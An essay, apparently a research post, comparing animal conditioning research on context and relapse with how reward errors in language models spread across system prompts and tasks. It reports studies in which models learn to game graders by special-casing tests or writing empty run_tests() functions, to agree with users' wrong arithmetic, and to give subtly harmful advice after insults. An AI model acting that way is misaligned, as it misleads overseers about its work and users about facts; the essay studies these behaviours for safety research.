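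Other laboratories have since found the effect with very similar tasks, but it did not appear in four experiments with a video game in which players learned to stop firing when a colored sensor warned of an attack. Extinction with one sensor did not make players' learning about another sensor more dependent on context. The players were still sensitive to context, because responses to the extinguished sensor returned in a new setting in both experiments that tested for this. So ambiguity can make unrelated learning more local, but it doesn't always. The results may differ because judging what happens to imaginary diners encourages people to reason about the restaurants, while playing a game doesn't encourage that kind of reasoning.

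Attention to context also changes with practice. In experiments by León and colleagues, students learned that one food caused illness in restaurant A and that another was harmless in restaurant B. After four trials with each food, students rated the harmful food as less likely to cause illness in restaurant B, and the harmless food as more likely to cause it in restaurant A. After 18 trials, switching restaurants had no effect on the ratings. The effect after four trials also disappeared if illness occurred in both restaurants, which suggests that the students had briefly treated restaurant A itself as a cause of illness.

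But practice does not generally make learning less dependent on context. Hall and Honey (1990) found that fear in rats depended on context after one training trial but not after many, while Bonardi, Honey and Hall (1990) found the reverse for taste aversions. In the lever-pressing experiments, even extensively trained rats pressed less in another chamber. Attention might explain these differences, but Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that part of their theory does little more than explain the conflicting results after the fact.

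### When many rewards have something in common

Training can also reward many different actions that share a property. Cotra worries about a case like this, in which a model learns a different trick for each reward error and all the tricks exploit the grader. Can an animal learn the shared property, or does it learn only the separate actions?

Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) trained two rough-toothed porpoises by rewarding a different action in each session. The trainers gave fish for new actions but not for actions they had rewarded in earlier sessions. At first they had to wait for the animals to do something different. Then, in one session, the second porpoise abruptly produced four new types of behavior. Both animals eventually performed actions that nobody had trained and that the species had not been known to perform.

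A porpoise that had learned a separate rule for each action would not have produced new ones, because none of the new actions had ever earned a reward. But the porpoises' behavior has a simpler explanation than a learned preference for novelty. Animals often vary their behavior more when a familiar action stops working, and the porpoises' familiar actions kept going unrewarded.

Page and Neuringer (1985) distinguished between these possibilities by training pigeons to peck two keys in sequences of eight. The pigeons earned food only if a sequence differed from their recent ones, and in one condition it had to differ from each of the last 50. They learned to produce highly varied sequences. They varied them much less when food came just as often regardless of what they did, so the reward for variety was causing the variation. The pigeons also learned to vary their sequences when the keys were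 one color and to repeat a fixed sequence when the keys were another. Even a very general way of behaving can therefore be tied to a cue if training rewards different behavior when the cue is absent.

Effort is another property that many rewarded actions can share. Eisenberger (1992) proposed that hard work comes to feel less unpleasant if rewards repeatedly follow it, much as a tone becomes attractive if food follows it. He called this learned industriousness. Because hard work feels somewhat similar across tasks, the change should carry over to new ones. Eisenberger and Masterson (1983) found that students who had worked on difficult problems later persisted longer and cheated less on a different task than students who had worked on easy ones. Clay and colleagues (2022) rewarded people for effort on a memory task. These people later chose harder arithmetic problems than people whose rewards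 had not depended on effort, even though effort no longer earned a reward.

If effort can spread this way, a reward error that rewards shortcuts might also teach something broader than the particular shortcut. This has not been established, even for people. The experiments rewarded hard work deliberately and consistently, and a few faulty tasks among many sound ones would be a much weaker lesson.

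Learned helplessness seemed for decades to be the best-known example of wide transfer. Seligman and Maier (1967) gave electric shocks to dogs hanging in a harness. One group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first but could not stop them. A day later, the researchers put the dogs in a box where they could escape shock by jumping over a barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks escaped, while most of those that had not been able to did not. A third group, which had received no earlier shocks, also learned to escape.

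Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, and had applied this lesson where it was false. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) reported a similar effect in students across very different tasks. Students who had faced unsolvable problems were later worse at escaping an unpleasant noise, and those who had faced an inescapable noise were later worse at solving anagrams.

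In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that their original explanation of learned helplessness was backwards. Later work, mostly on rats, indicated that passivity is the default, unlearned reaction to prolonged shock. The shocks activate serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, and these cells suppress attempts to escape. Animals that can stop the shocks learn that they have control, and a region of the prefrontal cortex then quiets those cells.

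On the revised account, the dogs that jumped over the barrier were the ones that had learned something about control, and this lesson spreads widely. Rats that could stop a series of shocks are later less affected by shocks they cannot stop, even in a different apparatus, and less affected by defeat in a fight with another rat. The passive animals behaved similarly in two different places without having carried a lesson from one to the other. Likewise, a language model that misbehaves in many situations after a reward error could have learned a general lesson, or the training could have weakened something that had been suppressing the misbehavior.

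## Is there good reason to carry these findings over to language models?

The psychologists who moved rats between chambers were studying animal learning, so most of the links between their results and reward errors in language models are inferences. Those inferences are reasonable if training a model resembles the way an animal learns. They could be reasonable even if the resemblance is slight, as long as very different kinds of learners respond similarly when rewards vary with context.

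### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, argues on Filan's AI safety podcast (2023) that the human brain and language models learn in closely similar ways. In his view, the brain learns mainly by predicting what its senses will pick up next, and a smaller amount of learning from reward then directs the resulting abilities. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then direct it with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Pope finds it startling how similar the two are.

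Pope thinks evolution is a much worse comparison. Evolution shaped people's reward circuitry but could not reward a particular person for a particular act, whereas developers choose the reward for each thing a model does in training. When somebody eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond and the person becomes more likely to eat it again, which Pope regards as ordinary reinforcement. A model rewarded for special-casing the number 7 is in much the same position. If Pope is right, conditioning experiments are a sensible source of evidence, because they study what reward does within one animal's lifetime.

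But Pope also tells Filan that deep learning is very hard to understand through analogies, especially for people who don't know its experimental results. And the interview is about how people come to have values, not about renewal or occasion setting. The resemblance is a reason to take the animal results seriously, but it doesn't show which of them hold for language models.

### Sorting experience by hidden cause

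A more exact argument comes from a theory of why context matters. In *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) propose that animals sort their experiences into groups and attribute each group to one hidden cause, a process called latent-cause inference. The animal doesn't need to know what the cause is, as long as it treats certain experiences as belonging together. Garrett and colleagues relied on a similar idea in their objection to the devaluation test.

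On each trial, the learner estimates which cause is at work. Before it takes the details of the trial into account, it favors causes that have already explained many trials:

P(old cause k) = Nₖ / (t + α)

P(new cause) = α / (t + α)

Here t is the number of trials so far, and Nₖ is the number the learner has attributed to cause k. The concentration, α, determines how readily the learner suspects a new cause. The learner multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, which is the probability of what it just observed if that cause is at work. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

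Suppose a rat has had 20 trials in room A, each with a tone followed by food, and has attributed them all to one cause. If α is 1, the old cause has a prior probability of 20/21 on the next trial, and a new cause has 1/21. The rat now hears the tone in room B, and no food comes. Every earlier trial had food and took place in room A, so suppose that under the old cause, the absence of food and the change of room each have a probability of 0.05. The likelihood is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. A new cause has no history, so the rat has no reason to expect food more than no food, or one room more than the other, and the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

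- Old cause: 20/21 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0024
- New cause: 1/21 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0119

After rescaling, the new cause has a probability of 0.83, so a single trial has made it five times as likely as the old one. If the food had failed to arrive in room A instead, the new cause would have reached only 0.21, so the change of room matters a great deal.

The learner keeps separate expectations for each cause, so most of what the rat learns from the missing food goes to the new cause, and the old expectation largely survives. However, *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) notes that a learner can update an old cause and infer a new one on the same trial. In this example the old cause still has a probability of 0.17, so the missing food should slightly weaken the old expectation.

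Renewal follows from the same calculation. Suppose the rat has 50 trials without food in room B and attributes them all to the new cause. The experimenter then plays the tone in room A, room B or an unfamiliar room C. With the same rough figures, the rat's expectations are:

| Test room | Probability that the training cause is at work | Expectation of food |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.33 |
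| B | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Room A is strong evidence that the training cause is back, so the rat expects food again (ABA renewal). Room C matches neither cause, so the rat is unsure which one applies and expects food to some extent (ABC renewal). Gershman and colleagues found both kinds of renewal when they simulated 20 training trials and 50 extinction trials with a concentration of 0.1 rather than 1. At 0.1, one trial without food in room B would give the new cause a probability of only 1/3, so the rat would need more evidence before it treated the situation as new.

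The theory also helps to explain why a Pavlovian response usually carries over to a new chamber even though extinction doesn't. Before extinction, the example rat's expectation is 0.94 in room A and still 0.80 in room B, because the rat knows of only one cause and a different room is fairly weak evidence of another.

If an abrupt change leads an animal to infer a new cause, a gradual change should lead it to revise the old one. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) tested this by gradually reducing how often a shock followed a tone. The fear did not return after a delay or after further shocks, as it did in animals given ordinary extinction. It also returned in animals for which the shocks became more frequent during extinction, so mixing some shocks into extinction was not enough to prevent its return.

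Rats don't show renewal if both training and extinction take place before they are about 22 days old. Gershman and colleagues explain this by setting α to 0, so that the learner attributes all its experiences to one cause and averages over them. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, prevented renewal in one experiment, though two earlier studies with different kinds of damage found it intact. On Gershman and colleagues' theory, a learner shows renewal only if it can separate its experiences into groups.

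Latent-cause inference can explain renewal, but so can the Rescorla-Wagner rule, as Paskewitz and colleagues showed by treating the chamber as a cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) describes a form of extinction that erases a memory, and argues that latent-cause models can't account for it. Still, the disagreement about mechanism helps the comparison with AI in one way, because if two such different theories both predict renewal, then renewal probably doesn't depend on the fine details of how a learner works.

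Like animals, language models have to distinguish between situations. The same sentence may continue differently in a contract and in a joke, so a model that predicts text well has to be sensitive to the kind of document it is processing. If reinforcement learning makes use of this sensitivity, a model might treat a reward error under one system prompt and its correction under another as separate situations. This is a guess, because the weight updates in reinforcement learning don't explicitly calculate the probabilities of hidden causes.

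### Artificial agents that relapse

Experiments on small neural networks provide more direct evidence. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021) simulated a robot that found its way through mazes using camera images. A neural network estimated how much reward each possible move would lead to, and it had no built-in concept of a context.

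In one T-shaped maze, the agent earned a small reward at the end of either arm. During training, under red light, the left arm brought a much larger reward. After 300 trials, the light changed to white and the extra reward disappeared. After another 300, the red light returned without the extra reward.

The agents kept turning left for about the first 50 trials under white light, so the behavior carried over to the new context. Then they gradually stopped. When the red light returned, they chose the left arm 59% more often than they had at the end of extinction. Rats in the experiment that inspired the simulation roughly doubled their choices of the formerly rewarded arm.

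Renewal depended on how many past experiences the agents could store for experience replay. Agents that could store 5,000 showed renewal, but when they could store only 150, the training trials soon dropped out of memory and new learning overwrote the old behavior. The agents with the smaller memory chose the left arm 14% less often when the red light returned.

Walther and colleagues also found that, at the end of training, the network's deeper layers responded to the red and white versions of the maze in almost the same way, although the images looked different. The responses diverged only during extinction, when the same move had different consequences under the two lights. By the end of the test, with the rewards equal again, most of that difference had gone.

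*Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (Kappel and Cheng, 2025) used a more detailed maze with 238 positions. The agent showed renewal when the light changed between phases, but not when it stayed the same. Some units in the network were active only at particular places in the maze, much like the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. The pattern of activity changed with the light, and the original pattern returned when the agent went back to the first context. Renewal again depended heavily on experience replay.

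Rewards aren't necessary for this kind of separation. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026), in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, showed 100 people a stream of 1,600 pictures while they did an unrelated task. The pictures came in pairs, and the pairings switched back and forth between two sets, so the same object might come before one object in the first set and a different object in the second. Half of the participants saw a black or white border showing which set was in use. Both groups later chose the correct partner more often than chance, and the border made no clear difference to their accuracy.

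Peck and colleagues then trained small networks to predict the next picture, without any signal for the context. Only networks whose random starting weights had a moderate spread learned the conflicting pairs from both sets. Networks with smaller starting weights, which are the usual default, did well on the set they had seen last, but when tested on the other set, they mostly gave answers from the recent one.

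So artificial networks can keep an earlier lesson for one context while learning a conflicting lesson in another, but they don't always. Whether they did depended on memory size in one case and starting weights in the other. Both networks were also tiny. Walther's had four hidden layers of 64 units each, and neither network had learned anything before its experiment.

### Are language models more like ghosts?

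That lack of prior learning matters to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) warns against treating animals as a model for how AI learns. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to discover by trial and error how to move its legs. Evolution has already supplied most of that ability. Language models get their head start from imitating internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the result as more like a ghost than an animal, an imperfect replica distilled from what people have written.

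In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy says that animals use reinforcement learning mainly for simple motor tasks, and that people hardly use it for tasks like solving problems. Patel, his interviewer, objected that human DNA, at about three gigabytes, can't store the strength of every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution must therefore supply more a way of learning than knowledge, which makes it less similar to training on text. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that training on text produces general abilities as well as knowledge.

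Karpathy's essay responds to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wants to build AI that learns from its own experience, as a squirrel does. Their debate is about where a mind's abilities should come from, not about reward errors. A reward error acts on a model that already has abilities, just as food in a conditioning chamber acts on an animal that already has them. Karpathy himself describes much of animal learning as fine-tuning on top of something powerful that already exists, which fairly describes teaching an adult rat to press a lever.

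The point about motor tasks is harder to answer. Pressing a lever is a simple movement, while special-casing a prime test is problem-solving. If reward works differently on the two, the lever experiments may be a poor guide. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi defends the view that people learn much as reinforcement learners do. thezvi reports that this view seems to give better predictions about other people and about the blogger's own behavior, but that is only an informal impression. The experiments with imaginary restaurants are more useful here, because the students had to judge causes rather than make movements, and they still showed effects of context.

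Karpathy suggests that language models, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals as planes are to birds, and he still recommends animals as a source of ideas. The analogy can support either side, because planes don't flap their wings but do stall, as birds do, when they meet the air at too steep an angle. The animal findings could likewise carry over to language models if they come from the problem of learning under changing rewards, and not from anything peculiar to animals.

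### Concepts, prompts and mixed training

Language models also start reward training with general concepts that rats lack. A model has processed many descriptions of cheating students, careless graders and legal loopholes. When it is rewarded for special-casing the number 7 in a prime test, training might strengthen something that all of these have in common, and the quirk could then spread to very different tasks.

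One reply is that animals don't start from nothing either. Pigeons generalize along a scale of colors partly because of what they could already see, and some animals learn properties as abstract as variety. Latent-cause inference and the gradient formula both depend on how similar two situations are to the learner. But this reply makes the comparison too easy to defend. If a quirk spreads from prime tests to spreadsheets, someone can always say that the model must have treated the two as similar. To avoid this, researchers have to measure similarity before they find out where the quirk appears, perhaps by comparing the network's internal activity on different prompts. Even that may not be enough, since training moved the contexts in Walther's network further apart.

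A second difference is that a language model can interpret its context, as GPT-5 may have done when strict instructions reduced its cheating. A model's behavior may therefore change under a new prompt for reasons unrelated to the contexts in which training rewarded it.

Researchers can control for much of this by choosing system prompts that say nothing about the quirk, such as prompts that give the model different names or employers, and by trying the same prompts on a copy of the model that never had the faulty reward. If only the model trained with the faulty reward behaves differently under the two prompts, the difference comes from that training. It also shouldn't matter that a prompt is text rather than a place. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) found strong renewal when the context was a brief local cue, and comparatively little when it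 was the birds' whole surroundings. What serves as a context seems to depend on what the animal has learned to use.

Another difference is that renewal experiments run training and extinction in separate phases, while developers often mix tasks and prompts within the same training run. A model might therefore encounter a broken test and a sound one within minutes of each other.

Learners can still separate contexts when training mixes them, and mixing may help. In Walther's agents, experience replay mixed old rewarded trials with new unrewarded ones, and renewal disappeared without replay. Peck's participants and networks learned from contexts that kept alternating. Animals also learn from mixed trials in experiments on occasion setting and contrast.

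The more serious worry is about training that isn't mixed. If a developer corrects a quirk in a separate stage, without any examples of the situations where it used to earn reward, the model is in a similar position to the agents with little memory, which lost the old behavior altogether. A large language model might not lose it, because correction under one prompt may barely change the weights that produce the quirk under another. The small-network experiments can't show whether it would.

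Developers also often train language models on text that earlier models wrote, whereas researchers in conditioning experiments don't use one rat's lever presses to train other rats. If some of that text contains a quirk but no longer comes with the system prompt that produced it, the next model learns the quirk without its context. Such reuse may have helped spread the habit of mentioning goblins, which comes up again below.

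This is a bigger problem for the experiments than for the theories. Training on those outputs in effect teaches the quirk again in many new contexts, and the Rescorla-Wagner example already suggested that such variety makes a behavior broader. But to measure how far a single reward error spreads, researchers have to keep the model's outputs out of later training data.

Finally, a language model may reason about being trained and change its behavior accordingly. The animal experiments offer little guidance about a learner that does this.

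### Four predictions

If the comparison is useful, it should predict what will happen when training rewards a language model for something its developers don't want. Research on animal conditioning and small networks suggests four predictions, all of which are inferences.

1. A quirk should spread further to similar contexts than to different ones. It should be most common under the system prompt where training rewarded it, and should become rarer as prompts become less similar. Walther's agents behaved this way when the test took place under a light of a new color. Renewal was stronger when the light was 70% red than when it was 30% red, and strongest under the original red light. It would count against the prediction if a quirk were equally common under every prompt, or if its frequency had nothing to do with a measure of similarity chosen beforehand.

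2. Contrast should tie a quirk to its cues. If a model earns reward for the quirk under one prompt and no reward for it under others, the quirk should become more local than if the model had trained under the first prompt alone. Contrast should also work better when the unrewarded examples cover many different prompts. The deeper layers of Walther's network separated the two lights only after the rewards began to differ. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same rewarded examples and give only one of them the contrasting examples.

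3. Correction should suppress a quirk without erasing it. If training stops rewarding the quirk under one prompt until it disappears, it should come back under some other prompt, before the model has received any new reward for it. The return should be strongest under the original training prompt. A corrected model should usually also relearn the quirk faster than a model that never had it. The agents with little memory are a warning that this prediction could fail, particularly if the correction takes place in a separate stage of training.

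4. Automatic responses should be more tied to their context than goal-directed ones. Researchers would need a test similar to outcome devaluation. For example, they could make it clear to the model that passing the tests no longer counts for anything, and then see whether it still special-cases the number 7. A model that carries on regardless would be acting out of something like habit, and its quirk should be more local than that of a model that stops. This prediction has the weakest support of the four. The rat experiments conflict on whether goal-directed control takes over in a new chamber, and a language model might stop simply because it interpreted the researchers' message as an instruction.

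## Do rewarded quirks in language models stay under the prompt where they were rewarded?

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and OpenAI trained it with a reward signal that scored how well answers fit that description. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the signal also happened to favor metaphors about goblins and other creatures. This was a reward error under a single system prompt, and OpenAI later measured where the resulting quirk appeared.

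### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those too. Since the launch, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. The investigators then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward favored the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

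Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response, relative to all other responses, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI tracked goblins and gremlins over the course of training, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. A quirk can look local because it is 78 times as common under one prompt as elsewhere, even when training has increased it by the same proportion everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that goblins start out in 1% of Nerdy answers and are 78 times rarer in other answers. If training makes them ten times as common everywhere, they reach 10% of Nerdy answers but only about 0.13% of the rest, and most goblins still appear under the Nerdy prompt.

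Equal proportional increases are equal changes in log-probability, the quantity in the earlier formula for how a reward under one prompt affects answers to another. By that measure, rewarding mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt affected other prompts almost as much as the Nerdy prompt itself. Goblins could have remained rare under other prompts because they were rare there to begin with. A prompt that asks for playful language probably brings out more of them even without a faulty reward.

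The figures from ordinary use look different. PC Gamer reports how goblin mentions changed under each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

On these numbers, goblin mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default, so the gap between the two grew greatly. Published readings of OpenAI's chart differ on Default, but the gap grew on either reading. The table compares two released models, which may differ in many ways besides the Nerdy reward, while OpenAI's other comparison tracked mentions during training. This may be why the two comparisons gave different results.

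The increases resemble a generalization gradient, with the largest under the prompts that sound most like Nerdy. This pattern is suggestive, but nobody measured beforehand how similar the prompts were, and OpenAI may have trained Quirky and Friendly with reward signals that had their own faults.

The case is harder to interpret because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. This reuse can separate a quirk from its original prompt. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The near-equal increases are evidence that the habit also spread in other ways, but only if OpenAI measured them before any reuse, which it doesn't specify in its account.

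In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, the only prompt under which training had rewarded goblin mentions, and those mentions dropped in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, whose training began before anyone found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about goblins or five other creatures, which Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists.

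### Four behaviors under fifteen prompts

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They taught two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four behaviors: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with a user's incorrect arithmetic, and cheating on programming tests. The cheating closely resembles special-casing the number 7. When asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter, a trained model wrote one that gave the right answer for the single example in the request and otherwise returned the text unchanged.

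The researchers trained a separate model copy for every combination of model, behavior and system prompt. There were 15 prompts and 120 trained copies in all. One prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Others told the model to be an angel, a merchant or an amnesiac, and one was a string of random characters. In this part of the study, the copies learned by imitating examples (supervised fine-tuning) rather than from reward.

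The researchers then tested every copy under its own training prompt and under the others. They defined narrowness as

Δ = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts)

where B is the rate of the behavior under a prompt. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. A large Δ means that the behavior is local, and a Δ near zero means that it is broad, provided the model learned it at all.

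For example, after Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so Δ was 16.6 points. After it learned to cheat on tests under the same prompt, it cheated at nearly the same rate under that prompt (69.0%) as under others (69.5%), so Δ was −0.5 points.

The researchers also trained the goblin habit under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and there Δ was 61.9. Without any reuse of outputs, most of the habit stayed under the prompt where the model had learned it. This makes it more plausible that reuse helped spread OpenAI's goblins, but the comparison is loose. These models were far smaller and learned from examples. Δ is also a difference between rates, whereas OpenAI compared proportions. If a behavior rises from one answer in a million to one in a thousand under other prompts,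 it becomes a thousand times as common, but Δ barely changes.

### Distance from the default

Zhao and colleagues expected the spread to depend on how a training prompt relates to the model's "default persona", the helpful assistant it acts as when it has no special instructions. As a fair test requires, they measured each prompt's similarity to this persona before training, when they could not yet see where a behavior spread. They ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt, averaged the activity in its middle layers, and measured how far each prompt's average pointed away from the average with no added system prompt.

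Behaviors learned under prompts further from the default were more local. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half and a third of the variation in narrowness, respectively. (The paper's abstract uses the word "similarity", but the researchers correlated narrowness with distance.) The researchers warn that the strength of the relationship varies between behaviors. Distance can help rank training prompts by how local a behavior will be, but it can't predict how far any one behavior will spread.

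Their explanation is that the default persona influences the model's behavior under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes something that all prompts share. If it produces a very different persona, training can change a part of the model that matters only under that prompt.

This is related to the prediction that a quirk should spread further to similar contexts, but that prediction concerns the distance between the training prompt and each test prompt, while Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the training prompt and the default. Their results also suggest that behavior spreads more easily in one direction. When they taught a model to mention goblins with no added system prompt, it did so in 40.2% of answers under a set of other prompts. When they taught it under those prompts instead, it mentioned goblins in only 0.4%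 of answers elsewhere. The distance between two prompts is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain the difference.

Competition between cues might explain it. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the task cue gains less associative strength when the context is more noticeable. Without a context cue, the task cue would gain all the strength, and the behavior would appear wherever the task does. A request to be an angel is presumably much more noticeable to a model than a request to be a helpful assistant, so distance from the default may partly measure how strongly a prompt competes with the task cue. This is an inference from the animal models, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

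Two of their other results fit this explanation. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same short system message, and then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. When the message was a session number, the model gave harmful answers 57.1% of the time with the message and 48.8% without it. When the message told the model it was a homunculus, an artificial creature made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The harmful behavior therefore depended much more on the homunculus message than on the session number.

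The other result is that behaviors learned under the same kind of unusual prompt spread by very different amounts:

| Behavior | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Agreeing with wrong arithmetic | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Cheating on tests | 78.0% | 27.0% |

In the goblin examples, users asked about many different topics, so the system prompt was the only cue that was always present. The cheating examples all included a description of how the answer would be scored, and the arithmetic examples all included an answer proposed by the user. Those cues are part of the request, so they remain when the system prompt changes. But these are only three behaviors, and they differ in other ways too.

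### Inside the network, and after earlier training

Zhao and colleagues also used activation patching to look for the part of the input that each behavior depended on. They gave the trained and original models the same input, replaced some of the trained model's internal activity at one layer with the original model's, and checked whether the behavior became rarer. They replaced the activity either at the system prompt or at the few tokens that mark the start of the model's answer, which are the same under every prompt.

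In models whose goblin habit was local, patching the system prompt greatly reduced the habit, while patching the start of the answer had little effect. Models that learned a broad goblin habit under the helpful-assistant prompt showed the opposite pattern. In a model that learned to cheat on tests under the same prompt, patching the start of the answer at a single layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%. Across the goblin and cheating models, more local behaviors depended more on the system prompt.

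Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens of the answer may carry the influence of the default persona. Those tokens might also carry information about the user's request, since a language model can draw on all the earlier text when it processes them. We would expect this if the competition explanation is right.

To test whether closeness to the default causes a behavior to spread, which correlations can't show, the researchers tried to change the closeness. They first trained a model on one behavior with no added system prompt, then trained it under a different prompt. When both stages taught goblins, average narrowness after the second stage was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. For test cheating, it was 5.8, compared with 51.0.

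Part of this is unsurprising, because the first stage had already spread the behavior everywhere. But the second stage also made goblins more common under prompts it did not use, raising their share of answers from 46.4% to 68.0%. The same training had almost no effect on other prompts in a model that had skipped the first stage. Earlier training on a different behavior also mattered. After a first stage of goblins, the narrowness of agreeing with wrong arithmetic fell from 20.7 to 7.4. How far a reward error spreads could therefore depend on what the model learned before it, much as an animal's history affects how much its learning depends on the chamber.

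In a cleaner version, the researchers first trained a model under a persona prompt to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would with no prompt. This brought the persona closer to the default without teaching a quirk. When they then taught the model one of the behaviors under the persona prompt, the behavior was broader in all nine comparisons. Under the Nerdy line, for example, the narrowness of test cheating fell from 18.5 to −0.1.

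In a control, the first stage made one unrelated persona imitate another. This left the Nerdy line about as far from the default as before, so narrowness should not have changed, but it rose from 18.5 to 26.0 for test cheating and fell from 26.0 to 16.9 for agreeing with wrong arithmetic. Changes of eight or nine points evidently happen for other reasons, which may also explain some of the smaller effects in the study. The largest effects, such as the fall from 63.5 to 4.8, are well beyond this range.

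### When the model finds the trick by itself

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment with reinforcement learning, which is the closest of their studies to a real reward error. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. They told the model in each problem that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but the grader also accepted a version of that function written by the model. The model could therefore write a test that checked nothing and earn the same reward as for a correct program. The researchers counted an answer as cheating only if it included such a test and its program was wrong.

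Throughout training, the system prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. The original model never cheated. The trained one cheated at these rates:

| System prompt at test | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Expert programmer (used in training) | 49.8% |
| None | 41.8% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% |
| "Do not resort to reward hacking" | 53.6% |

The average under the three prompts not used in training is 50.0%, so narrowness is about −0.2 points. The quirk was fully broad across these prompts, and forbidding it didn't help. (Zhao and colleagues could prevent nearly all of the cheating with an added penalty during training.)

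The prediction about similarity would fail if a quirk were equally common under every prompt, and this result comes close to that. But the experiment used only four prompts, and three of them could easily suit an ordinary programming assistant. Every problem also mentioned run_tests(), which may have cued the cheating under any prompt, just as a task light that still comes on in a new chamber can keep a rat pressing. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would have cheated as often if it had learned the trick while playing an angel or a homunculus.

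### Characters that resemble each other

A better test of the prediction would teach a model a different lesson in each of two contexts, then check whether it applies the lesson from the more similar context in a third. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models were fine-tuned on short stories about people. In some, a helpful character starts talking about bees whenever someone says not to do something. In others, a dismissive character starts talking about crows. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the model's usual assistant persona picked up the helpful characters' quirk more often. When a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters.

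Only the persona changed between tests of the same trained model, so this result supports the prediction more directly than the correlations do. However, the model was trained by imitating stories, not by reward.

The wording of two prompts can be a poor guide to how similar they are to a model. The assistant picked up more quirks from characters who had attended prestigious universities, such as Yale or Cambridge, than from otherwise identical characters who had attended less prestigious ones, although the universities played no part in the stories.

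A quirk can also spread to new settings but still depend on its original trigger. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful character who begins to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In live conversations about new subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of those in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite.

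There is therefore decent evidence that similarity matters when models learn by imitation. For learning by reward, the evidence consists of the goblin figures, which have several possible explanations, and a programming experiment in which the prompt made little difference. A much better test would be to repeat the 15-prompt comparison, training with a faulty reward instead of examples.

### From one exploit to another

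So far the task has mostly stayed the same while the prompt changed. A reward error can also spread to tasks where the original trick wouldn't work.

Models trained on the arithmetic game with editable files later cheated more often on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, and then used reinforcement learning with the faulty reward. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, showing them some of the tests and hiding the rest. Another model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had cheated, for instance by copying the expected answers into the program. The share that cheated rose from 4% before either stage of training to 41% after both in one model, and from 3% to 38% in another. In a third model, it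 was 3% after imitating the solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning.

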